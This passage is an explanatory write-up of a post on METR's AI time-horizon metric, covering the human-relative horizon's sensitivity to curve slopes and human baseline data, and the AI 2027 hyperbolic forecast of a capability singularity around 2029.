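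The post also gives a theoretical argument based on the formula for the human-relative horizon. The formula divides by β − βₕ, so this horizon becomes infinite once an AI system's success rate declines with task length as slowly as people's does. An infinite 50 per cent horizon is much harder to reach, because the success rate would have to stop falling altogether.

That makes a singularity in this measure quite likely but also less meaningful. Claude Opus 4.5 has a slope of −0.40, almost the same as the human one, and a human-relative horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The fitted curves give both people and Claude a chance of success below one in 100,000 on a task of that length. The author warns against taking the horizon figure literally.

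Small changes in the slope greatly change the human-relative horizon. If the slope for Opus 4.5 were −0.45 and its 50 per cent horizon stayed the same, its human-relative horizon would be between 1,000 and 3,000 hours. METR's fitting mistake, which it corrected after these calculations, had made all the slopes too gentle. Failures on easy tasks also make the slope gentler, so a system could move closer to the singularity by getting worse at them. One commenter suspected that this explained part of the result for Claude.

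The human data are another weak point. METR's payment scheme rewarded people for guessing or giving up early on tasks they might not finish, so the measured human success rates on long tasks are probably too low. The post tested a curve in which humans succeed on 50 per cent of 16-hour tasks instead of 22 per cent. This cut the human-relative horizon of Opus 4.5 from 800,000 years to 36 minutes, slightly less than that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The fitted singularity date moved by only a few months, to the end of 2026, but a measure this sensitive to the human data isn't precise enough to choose between curves.

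### The AI 2027 forecast

AI 2027, a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, argued that METR's trend itself may be superexponential and reach infinity at a finite date. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* makes its own case for a hyperbola but calls this claim controversial and not yet well supported for METR's measure. METR's argument that artificial general intelligence would have an infinite horizon supports some acceleration, but it doesn't determine when the acceleration starts or how strong it is, so a forecaster has to choose both.

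A hyperbola is a simple way to build in such a trend. Suppose that the horizon is 12 hours in February 2026, the next doubling takes four months, and each later doubling takes 10 per cent less time. The horizon passes a working month (167 hours) after about 14 months, roughly when an exponential would. It takes 31 months to complete 14 doublings and get close to 100 working years, compared with 56 months for the exponential. The singularity comes after 40 months, in mid-2029.

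The singularity date depends only on the length of the next doubling and the percentage by which each doubling is shorter than the one before. If that percentage is 5 instead of 10, the date moves from mid-2029 to late 2032, and if it is 15, the date moves to spring 2028. The current horizon has no effect, so the date would still be mid-2029 if the horizon were 12 seconds instead of 12 hours. The measurements therefore influence such a forecast only through these two quantities, and the percentage is very hard to estimate.

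The data fit a single break in 2024 better than continuous acceleration, but the evidence is weak because there are only a few points, each uncertain by about a factor of two. The average doubling time fell from 7.1 months before the 2024 pause to 3.3 months after it, or about 10 per cent per doubling. If it had been shrinking steadily, it should also have fallen within the later period, but it averaged 3.1 months between GPT-4o and o3 and 3.6 months between o3 and Opus 4.6. METR's corrections for Opus 4.6 would raise the second figure further.
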